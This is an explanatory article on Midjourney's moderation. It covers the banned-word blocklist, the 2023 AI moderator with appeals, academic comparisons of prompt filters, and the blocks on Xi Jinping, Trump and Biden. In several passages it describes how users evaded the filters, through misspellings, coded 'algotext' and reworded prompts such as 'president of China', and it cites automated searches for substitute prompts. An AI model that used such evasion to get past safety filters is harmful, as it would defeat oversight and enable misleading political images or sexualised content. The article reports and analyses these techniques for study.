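# Midjourney's banned-word filter, its blocks on politicians' names, and the tests of its election images

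## How the banned-word filter worked

Midjourney is an image generator that draws pictures to match a user's typed description, known as a prompt. A small company of the same name, run by David Holz, opened it to the public in July 2022. From the start, Midjourney refused prompts that contained certain words. It aimed the bans mainly at pornography and gore, but the list also included the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and the word "arrest". In May 2023 the company added an AI moderator, a language model that checks the whole prompt, but some single words still triggered refusals.

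Midjourney had a very small staff for the number of people it served. In August 2022 it had about ten people, no investors, and a community of roughly a million on the chat platform Discord, according to *‘An engine for the imagination’*, The Verge's interview with Holz. By March 2024 the company's website listed 11 employees and its Discord group had more than 19 million members, O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*.

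Most users typed their prompts into public channels, where the program replied with four pictures and other members could see both. Privacy cost extra. Holz thought this openness prevented much of the misuse, because people tend to restrain themselves when their names appear on every picture they make. He told The Verge that the trouble came from a few users who paid for privacy, spent a month making the most horrifying images they could and then tried to publish them on Twitter. He said the company banned words if it had to, and that it had banned "every word within a mile" of photorealistic gore.

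### From prompt to refusal

Before generating a picture, Midjourney's software compared the prompt with a blocklist of banned words and phrases. If the prompt matched an entry, the software refused it; otherwise, the prompt went to the image model. The refusal message could name the banned word, and it warned that anyone who circumvented the filter to break the rules might lose access.

When Associated Press journalists entered a blocked prompt in March 2024, they got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, and a second attempt produced the message "You have triggered an abuse alert", O'Brien reported. Some users who typed banned words lost access for a limited time, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn*. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* of April 2024 also allowed human moderators to warn, suspend or block users who "repeatedly violate"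 the terms of service. By June 2026 Midjourney had removed the word "repeatedly", so on paper one violation was enough. Holz said in late 2022 that the company banned people every day.

The moderators also kept the list current. They tracked how people used particular words and what kinds of pictures resulted, responded to users' complaints, and changed the bans from time to time. Public channels must have made this much easier for so small a staff, because any member who saw an offensive image could report it.

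Midjourney never published the list or its exact matching rules. The April 2024 guidelines name only kinds of content, such as detached body parts or people in showers, although PetaPixel wrote that the guidelines page lists the banned keywords. The guidelines also set a general standard of PG-13, an American film rating. The only detail they give about the filter is that the company "will block some text inputs automatically". TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a list of banned words in Midjourney?* described the list as constantly revised and pointed readers to a substitute that users maintained. When a refusal named the banned word, those users could add it to their list.

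In its simplest form the rule fits on one line. Let P be the set of words in the prompt and B the set of words on the blocklist:

refuse the prompt if P ∩ B ≠ ∅

The filter refuses any prompt that contains at least one banned word. It does not take anything else into account, including the rest of the sentence and the purpose of the picture.

Suppose the list holds only two words, "nude" and "gore". If a user asks for "visitors viewing a nude sculpture in a museum", the filter refuses the prompt because it contains "nude", even though the picture would be harmless. This is a false positive. If another user asks for "a battlefield covered in severed limbs", the filter lets the prompt through because it contains neither word, even though Midjourney's guidelines count detached body parts as gore. This is a false negative. Adding "limbs" to the list would block the battlefield prompt, but it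 would also block "an oak with bare limbs in winter".

The museum prompt resembles one that Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tested in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*. They gave five image generators, including Midjourney, 161 prompts on subjects that attract social stigma. All five refused every prompt that contained "nude" or a derivative of it, including prompts for museum visitors and a reworked Modigliani painting. Midjourney and Stability AI's models often produced comparable artistic nudes when the word was absent, so the researchers inferred that the flagging was probably based on keywords. They ran the tests in 2024, after the AI moderator arrived, so the inference also applies to that period.

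Actual matching was more complicated than the formula. Some entries were phrases, which a comparison of single words would miss. At least one entry seems to have matched strings of letters within words. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), a paper on writing prompts by computer, reported that Midjourney banned prompts containing the substring "Afghan" because of a copyright issue over a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. Such a rule would block more than a whole-word match, including a prompt for the mountains of Afghanistan, because "Afghanistan" contains "Afghan".

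Tim Boucher, a heavy Midjourney user with a background in content moderation, blogged about the filter in 2023 and took it to be a plain keyword list. It had blocked him only a handful of times, over words like "bathing", and he found it mild and mostly silly. He found that a trivial change to a blocked phrase could get it through, and argued that a rule so easily bypassed is "merely a pattern that is being matched against", not a policy. As a paying adult, he preferred a filter that could be bypassed and did not want the company to fix it.

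### The bans on reproductive anatomy

The best-documented false positives became public in February 2023. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, wanted a fun picture of a placenta as a gift for her friend Madeline Keenen, a cell biologist who studies the organ. Midjourney refused the prompt. The two found other refused words, and Rockwell sent the results to MIT Technology Review, according to The Intercept's later article *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*. The magazine reported that Midjourney refused "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "uterine", "urethra", "cervix", "hymen" and "vulva", but accepted "liver" and "kidney". Including "placenta", seven of the nine refused terms refer to female anatomy, one to male, and one to both.

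Holz defended the ban as a stopgap, telling the magazine it would keep people from making violent or sexualised images while the company "improves things on the AI side". His defence has some merit, because the underlying fault lay in the image model. It had learned from pictures scraped off the internet, and researchers at the University of Washington had found that models trained this way tend to sexualise women. Adding an entry to a blocklist costs almost nothing, while fixing a model means retraining it. Holz had told The Verge the year before that a single training run for an image model cost around $50,000 and that nobody got it right in one try.

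Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning and health at MIT, and Bill Howe of the University of Washington both criticised the ban. Howe told The Intercept in April 2023 that a company could remove the sexualised images from its training data, or balance them between men and women, but that this takes time and money, so "they lock down the prompts". He expected this approach to produce "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives", and complained that it made a scientific discussion of reproduction basically impossible.

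The Intercept had independently run into the filter when its reporter asked Midjourney for pills used in medication abortion, in the style of Matisse. Midjourney returned a message that the word "abortion" was banned. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 also refused, with a vaguer notice about its content policy. Midjourney also banned "condom", "IUD" and "speculum", but "stethoscope" produced images of an antique instrument. Renee Bracey Sherman, who directs We Testify, a nonprofit that publishes the stories of people who have had abortions, feared that word bans would cut poor people and women of color off from information they badly need. However, an image generator is an unusual place to look for medical information, and the bans more directly affected people who write about the subject or illustrate it.

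Although the list blocked a biologist's present, it let through the kind of material that Holz gave as the reason for having it. Rockwell got a blocked medical phrase past the filter by changing its spelling slightly, and the resulting images showed nudity and injuries unrelated to any medical treatment. The reporter repeated the experiment and got worse images.

The stopgap was still in place more than a year later. In the audit by Riccio and colleagues, Midjourney refused "menstruation" and "giving birth" based on the prompt alone, while the other generators mostly made a picture first and then withheld it. The same audit complicates the charge of prudishness. About 24 percent of 805 attempts across five generators met with some form of moderation, and Midjourney had the lowest share. It accepted a prompt for a breastfeeding baby that the other four rejected outright. Its false positives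 were comparatively few, but they were concentrated in women's health and the naked body. The researchers could test this only to a limited extent because repeated refusals put them at risk of a ban, which made Midjourney particularly hard to examine.

### How well the blocks held

The largest collection of evidence on evasion is the 7.4 million Midjourney prompts that Moriarty (2025) searched for gender stereotypes in *Prompting A Beautiful Young Woman*, a master's thesis in linguistics at Victoria University of Wellington. She incidentally found that Midjourney was still blocking words such as "lingerie", "bikini" and "underwear", and that users had developed a covert vocabulary that got them much the same pictures. She named it "algotext", after "algospeak", the code words that social media users adopt to get past moderation software. It includes altered spellings and innocent-looking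 words that suggest the blocked thing. In *How AI-generated images are reinforcing gender stereotypes*, an article on the research, Moriarty wrote that one misspelling of a banned word was used prolifically.

At least some of those prompts are older than the thesis. It quotes one from 2023, and Moriarty (2024), in *Beautiful, young, white, and blonde*, a seminar on the same work, cited version 5 of Midjourney, released in March 2023. Her evidence may therefore reflect the filter around the time the AI moderator was introduced more than the filter of 2025. A collection of prompts also shows what people typed better than it shows how often the filter stopped them, so it cannot provide a failure rate. It does establish that evasion was common and not limited to a few experts.

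Her figures also suggest why the blocklist was weighted towards women's bodies and underwear. Users asked for pictures of women twice as often as for pictures of men, and their descriptions of women focused on looks. If moderators banned words according to the pictures people were making with them, as Holz described, the list would become weighted that way without anyone intending it. The Intercept, though critical, also thought that the developers were not deliberately censoring information about women's health.

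A longer list would probably still have left workarounds. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* described a program that searches automatically for substitute wording, and it found a prompt without the banned word that reproduced the image behind the "Afghan" ban. When the researchers treated the substitutes as banned too, the program found others. Few users would run such a search, and Moriarty's prompts suggest that they didn't need to.

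Midjourney sometimes produced offensive images from inoffensive prompts. According to Thalen's Daily Dot article *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art*, Boucher reported in 2024 that version 6 produced images of naked women in response to ordinary requests, and Midjourney banned him. The fault was in the image model. The prompts broke no rule and contained nothing for the word filter to catch, so these were not false negatives. Midjourney acknowledges in its guidelines that this happens occasionally and asks users to delete such images themselves.

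## Filters that judge the whole prompt

Midjourney introduced an AI moderator in May 2023 to solve a problem with word bans. In March, fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest, made with version 5 of its image model, had spread on social media, and the company had responded by banning the word "arrest". The ban also blocked users who wanted an arrest scene from a police drama. The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system* reports that the company launched the moderator alongside version 5.1 and called it "much more intelligent and nuanced" than word blocking. It effectively replaced the word list immediately for version 5 and older models.

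### Two checks and an appeal

Every prompt first went through a quick automatic check, and those it didn't flag went on to the image model. If the check flagged a prompt, the user could appeal, and a stronger AI model then examined the same prompt and upheld or lifted the refusal.

Midjourney called this second check "quite expensive" and limited appeals to 25 a day. Successful appeals did not count toward the limit, so it affected only people whose prompts the stronger model kept rejecting. The company planned to adjust the number as traffic and costs changed. It hoped the two layers would give innocent prompts an "almost 100% chance" of getting through, The Decoder reported.

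In a hypothetical example, users send 10,000 prompts in a day, and 100 of them break the rules. The quick check catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless prompts, or 1 percent.

| Invented example | Passes the quick check | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Violating prompts | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All prompts | 9,811 | 189 | 10,000 |

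Even if every refused user appeals, the compute-heavy model runs on only 189 of the 10,000 prompts, less than 2 percent. If it used 100 times as much compute per prompt as the quick check, the whole system would use 10,000 + 189 × 100 = 28,900 units, where one unit is the compute for one quick check. Running the compute-heavy model on every prompt would use 1,000,000 units.

The quick check wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless prompts, but violations are so rare that more than half of the flagged prompts are harmless. If the stronger model makes no mistakes, all 99 users whose harmless prompts were refused can get their pictures by appealing, but if only 60 appeal, the other 39 prompts stay refused.

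Appeals can't correct the 10 false negatives, because users who got the picture they wanted have no reason to appeal, and the stronger model never examines their prompts. Appeals can even add false negatives. If the stronger model wrongly clears 2 of the 90 violations that the quick check caught, the total rises from 10 to 12. Midjourney's design therefore helped innocent users, but the company could catch no more violations than the quick check flagged.

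The AI moderator was still running in March 2024. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that when the news site GZERO asked for a picture of Joe Biden and Trump shaking hands, it received the message "Our AI moderator thinks this prompt is probably against our community standards". Associated Press journalists got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning the same month, which suggests that some form of blocklist was running alongside the AI moderator, even after the company changed its filters the year before.

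### Word lists measured against other filters

Outsiders cannot switch Midjourney's filters on and off, so researchers compare filters by attaching them to open models. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of risky content, two of them political. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator, with one filter at a time. They made two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if an automatic detector found the risky content in either picture.

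Their word list had 202 terms for political figures and 27 for political metaphor, which covers satire and symbolic attacks. They compared it with three other filters. One is a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort prompts into risky and harmless. The other two, NSFW-I and Q16, examine the finished picture. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a risky image, so a lower number is better.

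| Filter | Political figures | Political metaphor | Average, 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91.4% | 88.6% | 79.0% |
| Word list | 17.8% | 18.9% | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 30.7% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Q16 (images) | 75.7% | 59.5% | 51.0% |
| NSFW-I (images) | 91.2% | 88.3% | 66.2% |
| All four together | 17.7% | 14.7% | 8.9% |

The word list was the best single filter overall, with a large lead on political figures. Adding the other three filters to it improved that result by only a tenth of a percentage point. The text classifier did slightly better than the word list on political metaphor, which depends less on particular names.

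These results overstate how well a list of names would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues took the names from the same prompts they then used to test the list, so it could hardly miss a politician. A company has to guess in advance whom its users will ask for, and it would have to list many names, since Trump accounted for about 10 percent of the political-figure examples and Biden for less than 4 percent. The benchmark also treats any picture of a political leader as risky, even an official portrait, so looking for names is nearly the whole task. NSFW-I had little chance of doing well because it looks for pornography.

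The political-figure result is also hard to reconcile with another number in the paper. The researchers report that their list recognised 99.8 percent of the political-figure prompts, which should have left the generator almost nothing to draw, yet 17.8 percent still count as failures. The ranking of the filters may well be right, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

A larger gap is that the study tested only risky prompts, so it did not measure false positives. A filter that refused everything would have received the best possible score, zero. The list contains "power" and "control" under political metaphor, and "bag", "cash", "dark" and "store" under other headings. A public service that used it would refuse many requests for ordinary pictures, such as a woman carrying a bag.

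Liu, Khakzar and colleagues had earlier tested filters on both harmless and harmful prompts in *Latent Guard* (2024). They gave Midjourney's word list as their example of a cheap and easy filter that often fails because users can rephrase their prompts. Their own filter, also called Latent Guard, keeps a list of forbidden concepts and compares the prompt's meaning with them.

Image generators already contain a text encoder, a component that turns words into lists of numbers. Latent Guard adds a small trained layer that places a prompt close to a forbidden concept if the prompt expresses it. The researchers trained this layer on pairs such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", so that it learned to concentrate on the part of the sentence that matters. For each forbidden concept c, the filter measures the distance D between the concept and the prompt p, and applies a threshold γ:

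refuse the prompt if D(c, p) < γ for at least one c

Unlike a word list, which requires an exact match, this rule catches prompts that are close in meaning to a listed concept. Listing "murder" can therefore catch a prompt about a killing that never uses the word. The operator can also add a concept without retraining the system.

The researchers tested the filters on 145 concepts left out of the training. About half of the prompts were harmless, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The language model in the comparison classified each prompt as safe or unsafe without using a list.

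| Share of prompts classified correctly | Forbidden word present | Synonym used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% |

The plain list beat both more sophisticated filters when the forbidden word was present. When prompts used synonyms instead, the list did slightly worse than guessing, flagging more harmless prompts than harmful ones. On two sets of prompts from other researchers, the list classified 47 and 49 percent of prompts correctly, and Latent Guard 79 and 70 percent. Those results are a fairer guide because Liu and colleagues generated their own test prompts by machine, in the same way as their training prompts. Their language model was small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters, and its scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

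Word lists still have advantages. Matching words needs no AI model, whereas the language model in this test took 0.383 seconds per prompt, and Latent Guard added about a millisecond to the encoding that the generator does anyway. Lists are also predictable, because the same word brings the same refusal every time, and the message can show the user which word to change. A language model's decision on a long prompt is harder to predict or explain.

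Filters also differ in how quickly they can be changed. A moderator can add a name to a banned-word list within minutes of a fake picture going viral. Liu and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier would need retraining to block, for example, a new American president's name. A language model that works from written instructions is somewhere in between, because its operator can rewrite the instructions quickly but then has to check how the model applies them.

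### Words in context

Comparing meanings helps a filter catch reworded prompts but is less useful for letting through harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. If "nudity" is a forbidden concept, a filter like Latent Guard may refuse a prompt for a picture of visitors looking at a nude sculpture, because the concept is present. To allow that picture, a filter has to judge how the prompt uses the concept.

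The 2024 audit by Riccio and colleagues compared Midjourney, after the AI moderator arrived, with three models from Stability AI and with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, accessed through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. Midjourney drew a pole dancer and an exotic dancer, both of which the other four models refused on the prompt alone. It was the only one that did not reject a prompt about anorexia outright, and it accepted all five prompts about physical appearance. All five models refused "an online sex-worker", and Midjourney and two others refused a prompt for a victim of sexual abuse.

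Midjourney and the Stability AI models also accepted all 13 prompts on politics and ideology. DALL-E 3 interfered with 12 of them, blocking "a fascist president" and returning fewer pictures than usual for "a liberal president", but it drew "a communist dictator" normally. The results suggest that Midjourney did not block politics as a subject in general, but they do not test its name blocks, because the prompts describe types of leader and official.

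On most of these subjects, Midjourney's behaviour fits a filter that judges the whole prompt. The blanket refusals of "nude" look more like word matching, but Midjourney's rules prohibit nudity in general, so a language model that applied them literally would refuse the museum prompt too. The researchers did not repeat their prompts to see whether the results varied, so a single refusal is weak evidence about any one subject.

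The fake pictures of Trump's arrest are the clearest example of why a filter needs to consider context. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Moderator* that a rule against them makes sense only if it covers Trump and the arrest together. Blocking his name alone would also stop harmless portraits, and blocking arrests alone would also stop harmless crime scenes. A word filter could approximate the combined rule by refusing prompts that contain both "Trump" and "arrest", but a user could write "handcuffs" instead. A good rule would have to recognise the combination however the user words it.

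Moderator changes the image model itself rather than filtering prompts, and is unrelated to Midjourney's AI moderator. An administrator writes a rule that names an object, an action or a style, and chooses whether to remove it, replace it or cover it with a mosaic. The system has the model generate the unwanted pictures, trains a copy of the model on them, and records how the copy's weights (its internal numbers) change. It then subtracts that change from the original model's weights, which makes the model worse at drawing those pictures.

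One of their examples is a fake advertisement in which the actor Tom Hanks promotes McDonald's. Simply subtracting the change for the whole scene would also damage the model's ability to draw Hanks or an ordinary McDonald's advertisement. The researchers therefore add those two abilities back:

new weights = old weights + (change for Hanks + change for McDonald's advertising − change for both together)

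In a test with 32 Stable Diffusion users, 65 percent failed to produce the forbidden content within 15 attempts. The other 35 percent succeeded but needed on average 8.3 times as many attempts as before. Each rule also requires a round of training, so in an emergency the method is slower to deploy than a word list. Wang and colleagues present it as an addition to filters, and they acknowledge that replacing the arrest with another action may still produce a false, though less serious, picture.

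### How Midjourney moderates in 2026

Midjourney now has to moderate pictures as well as words. In *External Image Editor*, Midjourney announced a test of an editor that lets users upload a picture and alter it with typed instructions, alongside a test of "a more nuanced and intelligent V2 AI moderator". A text filter alone would be badly suited to such a tool, because a user could upload a photograph of a politician and type "add handcuffs", an instruction that names nobody and contains nothing offensive.

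In April 2024, Midjourney's guidelines mentioned automatic blocking only of text inputs. The 2026 version covers "some text and image inputs" and adds that an input is not necessarily allowed just because the system did not block it. The company thus expects the system to miss some prohibited inputs and holds users responsible for them. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, captured this version on 11 September 2026 and had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October.

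Human moderators still supplement the automatic checks, and users can report pictures to them on Discord or the website. Midjourney's rules also apply to private messages, deleted images and pictures made in Stealth Mode, the paid privacy setting. They prohibit images for political campaigns and any attempt to influence an election, whether or not the prompt names a politician. Midjourney threatens users who misuse its image editor with suspension or a ban without a refund, and promises especially strict action over sexualised images of real people.

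False positives are still common enough that Midjourney warns customers about them. Its help article on video, updated in June 2026, tells people who work with uploaded images that "seemingly innocent prompts may be blocked by our filters". Users are not charged for blocked jobs. The guidelines don't name the AI moderator or mention a right of appeal, so it is unclear whether the 25 daily appeals allowed in 2023 still exist.

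At least one part of the system still checks single words. Users can add "--no" to a prompt, followed by things they do not want in the picture. According to *No*, Midjourney's help page for this command, the moderation system reads each word after "--no" independently. If someone who wants a medieval scene types "--no modern clothing", the system reads it as "no modern" and "no clothing", and may warn them for requesting nudity. Midjourney recommends describing the clothes that the people in the picture should wear instead.

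## Why Midjourney blocked Xi Jinping, and later Trump and Biden

Midjourney has blocked prompts that name particular politicians for two different reasons. In 2022 it blocked Xi Jinping, and Holz argued that this served its users in China. In March 2024 it blocked Donald Trump and Joe Biden ahead of that year's US presidential election, because Holz did not want to spend his time policing political speech. Critics called the Xi block censorship. The later block drew milder objections, mainly that it would do little about political disinformation.

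### Holz's case for blocking Xi

The Xi block became widely known on 30 March 2023, when The Washington Post published Stanley-Becker and Harwell's *How a tiny company with few rules is making fake images go mainstream*. They reported that users could make fake pictures of Biden, Vladimir Putin and other world leaders, but not of Xi. In *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping*, PetaPixel got a portrait of Biden surrounded by Disney characters, but the same request with Xi's name produced the message "The phrase 'President Xi' is banned".

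Holz had explained the block to users on Discord in 2022. According to Fox News, he said the company had banned Xi only after users abused the system. He wanted to "minimize drama". He argued that political satire was taboo in China and would at some point "endanger people in china from using the service". He thought that Chinese people's access to the technology did some good in the world, whereas "random people" satirising Chinese politics on Midjourney added very little.

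Holz did not make clear whether the danger was that the Chinese authorities would punish people for using Midjourney or that they would cut off access to it. He could have protected most people from punishment by stopping only users in China from making such pictures, but the government might have blocked the service over pictures made anywhere. The risk of losing access therefore better explains why he applied the rule to everyone, and it fits his complaint about "a ton of people" trolling China with the system.

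### The censorship dispute

Henry Ajder, an AI researcher based in Britain, told the Post that the block would limit Chinese activists' critical work inside and outside the country. He also saw a double standard in letting users target Western leaders but not the leaders of other nations.

Holz could partly answer the charge of a double standard, because Americans run no comparable risk by using a program that mocks Biden. He could therefore treat the two leaders differently without favouring Xi. It is harder to explain why Midjourney did not block Putin's name, since Russia also punishes people for political speech. According to Stanley-Becker and Harwell, Holz said the company had blocked words connected with several countries after complaints from local users, but he refused to publish the list. Outsiders therefore could not check how consistently he applied the principle, or whether anyone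 in China had asked for the Xi block.

Sarah McLaughlin of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, made the fullest case against the block in Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’*. She distrusted Holz's defence of censorship because it benefited him. She also thought he contradicted himself by treating his program as important enough that it had to reach China, but not important enough for a ban on mocking one of the world's most powerful authoritarians to matter. This is one of her weaker points, since a tool can be valuable for many purposes even if its owner forbids one.

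McLaughlin's stronger objection was to the rule's reach, because it extended local Chinese restrictions to users everywhere, including in the United States. In 2020, the video service Zoom had shut down online memorials for the Tiananmen massacre held by users in Hong Kong and the United States. After criticism, it promised to stop applying Chinese law outside mainland China. McLaughlin argued that Midjourney had drawn the opposite lesson, and that such concessions reward governments for repression at home. She asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, would be the next leader blocked.

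A block that covered only China would have been hard for Midjourney to enforce, a difficulty that Zoom's example doesn't address. Some people in China reached Discord through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and paid through agents, according to AppMaster, a software company that publishes technology news. The block would have missed many of the people it was meant for. This is a reason for a worldwide rule, although Holz does not seem to have offered it.

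McLaughlin also found it paternalistic of Holz to speak for Chinese users, some of whom might want to satirise their own government. In late 2022, protesters in cities across China had held up blank sheets of paper to represent everything they were not allowed to say. Holz had weighed Chinese people's access against foreigners' jokes, but on both McLaughlin's argument and Ajder's, the block also limited what Chinese people could express.

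### Whether Midjourney was available in China

People in China used Midjourney through VPNs, which weakens Holz's argument because they had no official access for him to protect. In March 2023, he blamed a surge of throwaway accounts on a how-to video that had probably gone viral in China, according to The Verge's *AI image generator Midjourney stops free trials*.

Midjourney was also planning a proper Chinese service. Notes from Holz's regular office hours with users mentioned an "expansion to China" in April 2023 through QQ, a messaging platform owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Jiang reported this in *Midjourney’s fate in China is up in the air*, after an account called Midjourney China invited people to join a test on QQ on 15 May. The invitation disappeared within a day.

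That account's connection to Midjourney is doubtful. TechNode (2023) took it for the company's official account and reported that newcomers would get 25 free images. But two individuals owned the Nanjing company behind it, and sources at Tencent denied any official collaboration. RADII's *Is Midjourney’s Arrival in China Just Fake News?* describes screenshots in which Midjourney employees apparently told a user that their QQ version was in early closed testing and that he should distrust any link he saw. RADII could not authenticate the screenshots.

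The plan gives some support to McLaughlin's suspicion of a commercial motive. Holz had told users, "We're not motivated by money", and he may have meant it, but by April 2023 his company had a business reason to avoid offending the Chinese government. The plan became known months after he introduced the block, so it does not prove that he had China's market in mind at the time.

The block was also easy to get round. Stanley-Becker and Harwell found that Midjourney refused "Jinping" and "Chinese president" but quickly produced a picture of Xi for "president of China". A Taiwanese website offered a guide to mocking him with Midjourney and featured many pictures of Winnie the Pooh, a character that China censors because people use it to taunt Xi. If satire really endangered Chinese users, the block gave them little protection. It may still have reduced the number of such pictures, mostly by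 deterring less determined users.

Whether Midjourney still blocks Xi's name is unknown. The company introduced an AI moderator in May 2023, but it could have kept the name on a list or set the moderator to reject it. Boucher (2023) wrote about political refusals that July and treated Xi's name as long blocked, but he did not report a new test.

### The pictures of Trump's arrest

In the United States, Midjourney blocked a word before it blocked a politician's name. On 20 March 2023, when people expected New York prosecutors to charge Trump, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, posted pictures of an imaginary arrest on Twitter. He shared 50 images in all, which showed the police seizing Trump in the street, his family's reaction, his life in jail and his escape to what looked like a McDonald's, BuzzFeed News reported. His first post had well over five million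 views when The Decoder published *Fake images of Trump's arrest herald the Deepfake era*.

Higgins had written that he was making the pictures while waiting for the arrest, and he thought flaws such as the oddly drawn legs showed they were fake, but some people on Twitter believed they were real. Two days later he said that Midjourney seemed to have banned him. The company did not comment, so Higgins is the only source for the ban. He didn't resent it, and said he had probably been pushing his luck.

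Midjourney then banned the word "arrested", but the ban was easy to get round. When The Verge tried "Donald Trump being arrested", the prompt was blocked, but "Donald Trump in handcuffs surrounded by police" produced the same kind of picture. One subscriber cancelled a $50-a-month plan in protest at the ban on an ordinary word. The Decoder pointed out that the ban came too late to affect the pictures that had prompted it.

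Several reports treated the end of Midjourney's free trials, on 28 March, as another consequence of the fakes. Holz had cited "extraordinary demand and trial abuse", and the Post suggested that he meant misuse of the technology. He told The Verge that he meant people opening throwaway accounts to get free images while the company was short of graphics chips, and The Verge corrected its story. His explanation is convincing, because ending the trials would not have stopped Higgins. He had used version 5, and trial users had access only to version 4, according to Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza*.

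Holz had not settled on a policy for pictures of real people. In January 2023 he described Midjourney as "more the Disney of the space", according to Hetzner's *What is Midjourney?* (2023). By the end of March he was telling users that there was a case for going "full Disney" or "full Wild West", that everything in between was painful, and that Midjourney was in between. The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation, but finally comes to the web* pointed out that continuing to add words to the banned list would make the product less useful.

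### From political scenes to names

When Higgins made his pictures, Midjourney's guidelines did not explicitly mention politics. By June 2023 the company had added a rule against making images for political campaigns or to influence an election. It also began to refuse to make some pictures of American politicians. In July, Boucher got a "banned prompt" warning when he tried to generate a violent courtroom scene with Trump, although he had made many variations of it in April. The company said its reasons for refusing included disrespectful or misleading portrayals of public figures.

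Midjourney was not yet blocking Trump's or Biden's name altogether in February 2024. That month, Bloomberg asked for a picture of Trump covered in spaghetti. An older version of Midjourney made it, but the newer version refused, according to Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season*. Early in March, users were still making pictures of Biden eating ice cream. But on 13 March, Associated Press journalists could not get a picture of the two men shaking hands. The next day, PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* reported that Midjourney had refused a prompt that named neither man.

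| Date | Subject of the prompt | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2023 | Trump in handcuffs, surrounded by police | Picture | The Verge |
| April 2023 | Trump jumping off a table in court | Picture | Boucher |
| July 2023 | The same courtroom scene | Refusal | Boucher |
| July 2023 | Biden in a hospital gown | Refusal | Boucher |
| February 2024 | Trump covered in spaghetti | Picture from old version, refusal from new | Engadget |
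| Early March 2024 | Trump in a tiny electric car | Picture | O'Brien |
| 13 March 2024 | Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach | Refusal | O'Brien |
| March 2024 | The 45th and 46th US presidents holding hands | Refusal | PetaPixel |

Until March 2024, whether Midjourney blocked a prompt depended largely on what the politician was doing in the picture, as one would expect from a filter that evaluates the whole prompt. After that, it blocked even prompts for a handshake.

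The Associated Press and PetaPixel got a "banned prompt" message, while Nover got a message from the AI moderator. That difference is weaker evidence of a separate name block than it seems, because the AI moderator evidently used the "banned prompt" wording too. Boucher had received that warning in 2023 from a filter that let him appeal to a second AI. A list containing only Trump's and Biden's names also would not have blocked PetaPixel's references to presidents by number. Either Midjourney had listed such phrases as well, or the AI moderator identified the presidents from them.

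A later error message is better evidence of a name block. In the summer of 2024, a journalist who asked for pictures of the two candidates got a message that the Midjourney community had voted to prevent the use of their names "during election season". PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President* (2024) reports that Engadget got pictures of Trump that summer just by asking for the US president.

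### Holz's reasons for the election block

In February, a month before the block, Holz told users that the company was "close to hammering" pictures of Trump and Biden for the next 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report that Boucher quoted on his blog. He said he made Trump pictures himself and found Trump "aesthetically really interesting", but thought it better to pull back during the election. He expected to introduce any ban without announcing it.

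At his office hours on 13 March, he called the clampdown temporary and said it would make the tool harder to abuse. He said political speech did not interest him, but he did not want to spend all his time policing it either. Nover called the ban "the easy way out". It makes practical sense for such a small company, because banning two names saves it from having to decide which pictures of Trump are satire and which could mislead a voter. But the ban also blocks harmless jokes and portraits along with the fakes.

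Holz also warned that people determined to make deepfakes would find other systems that they could tune to a particular person and that would work better than Midjourney. If he was right, the company would have gained little from examining each political picture more carefully, but its name block would not have stopped serious fakers either. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, had made a similar point to Bloomberg in February, saying that banning the two men's images on Midjourney would not solve the much larger problem of political disinformation. Engadget thought the ban would mainly protect Midjourney from criticism.

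The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, was more positive. It had criticised Midjourney in a report on election images earlier that month, and its head of research, Callum Hood, told O'Brien that blocking the candidates would "help seal a major weakness". The report may have hastened the decision, but Holz had raised the idea before CCDH published it.

Boucher objected on principle, arguing that all speech is political in some sense, so nobody can cleanly separate the political part and remove it. He did not trust a private company with no outside oversight to try. His experience with the 2023 system had not reassured him, because his appeals had failed and, when he tried to notify the developers, he was told that his prompt had expired.

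Holz's lack of interest in political speech may also help explain why Midjourney stayed out of the technology industry's election accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in February 2024 to combat AI deepfakes that deliberately trick voters. O'Brien reported that Midjourney was the only maker of a leading image generator that did not join. A month after the accord, Midjourney adopted a restriction that went beyond the accord's stated aim in one respect, by also blocking pictures that could not have deceived anyone.

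The reported community vote is hard to reconcile with how Midjourney introduced the block. Holz had presented the decision as the company's own, and some users complained in March that Midjourney had not properly told them about the change. The guidelines had long included the line "We are not a democracy". Midjourney may have polled its users at some point, but it is not known how many voted or what they were asked.

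### The rules after the 2024 election

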